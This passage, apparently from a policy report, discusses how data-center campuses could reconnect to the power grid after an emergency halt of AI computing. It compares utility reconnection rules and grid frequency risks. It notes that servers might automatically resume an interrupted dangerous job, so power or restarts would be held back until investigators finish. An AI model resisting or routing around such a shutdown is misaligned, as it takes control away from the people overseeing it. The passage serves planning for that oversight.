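Reconnection would also have to be gradual. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* says the rate at which large loads return is as important to operators as the rate at which power plants change their output. Reconnection, unlike the halt, would rarely be urgent, so operators could do it slowly.

The rules that Zahedi and his co-authors compared vary widely. Under Southern Company's cap, six campuses returning together would raise demand by at most 120 MW per minute. Dominion and AEP ask customers for a plan for returning in stages, and ERCOT's proposal at the time called for disconnected sites to return at different times. PG&E, which serves much of California, requires a site to get permission from its control center before returning.

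PG&E's approach fits an AI halt best, because the grid might be ready for the load long before officials were ready to let the computers restart. After a fault, a site's owner normally wants to reconnect as soon as the voltage is steady. But servers that regained power after a halt might automatically resume the interrupted jobs, including the dangerous one. Someone would have to keep the breakers open, or make sure the servers couldn't restart those jobs, until investigators had finished.

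Restoring power and restarting the jobs are also separate shocks to the grid. A campus might return at idle without trouble and then add hundreds of megawatts within seconds when its chips start working together. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) warns that a sudden start could lower the grid's frequency enough to trigger automatic load shedding or a cascade. It proposes limits on the size of the increase and the time over which it happens, based on how the local grid responds.

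India's demand in 2020 rose by about 28,600 MW in the hour after its low point, an average of roughly 480 MW per minute. Operators managed it because the hydropower plants they had just turned down were still ready to produce. After an AI halt lasting days, many of the power plants that had supplied the data centers might have shut down, and some need hours to restart. Grid operators would therefore need to know the restart schedule well before the data centers began reconnecting.
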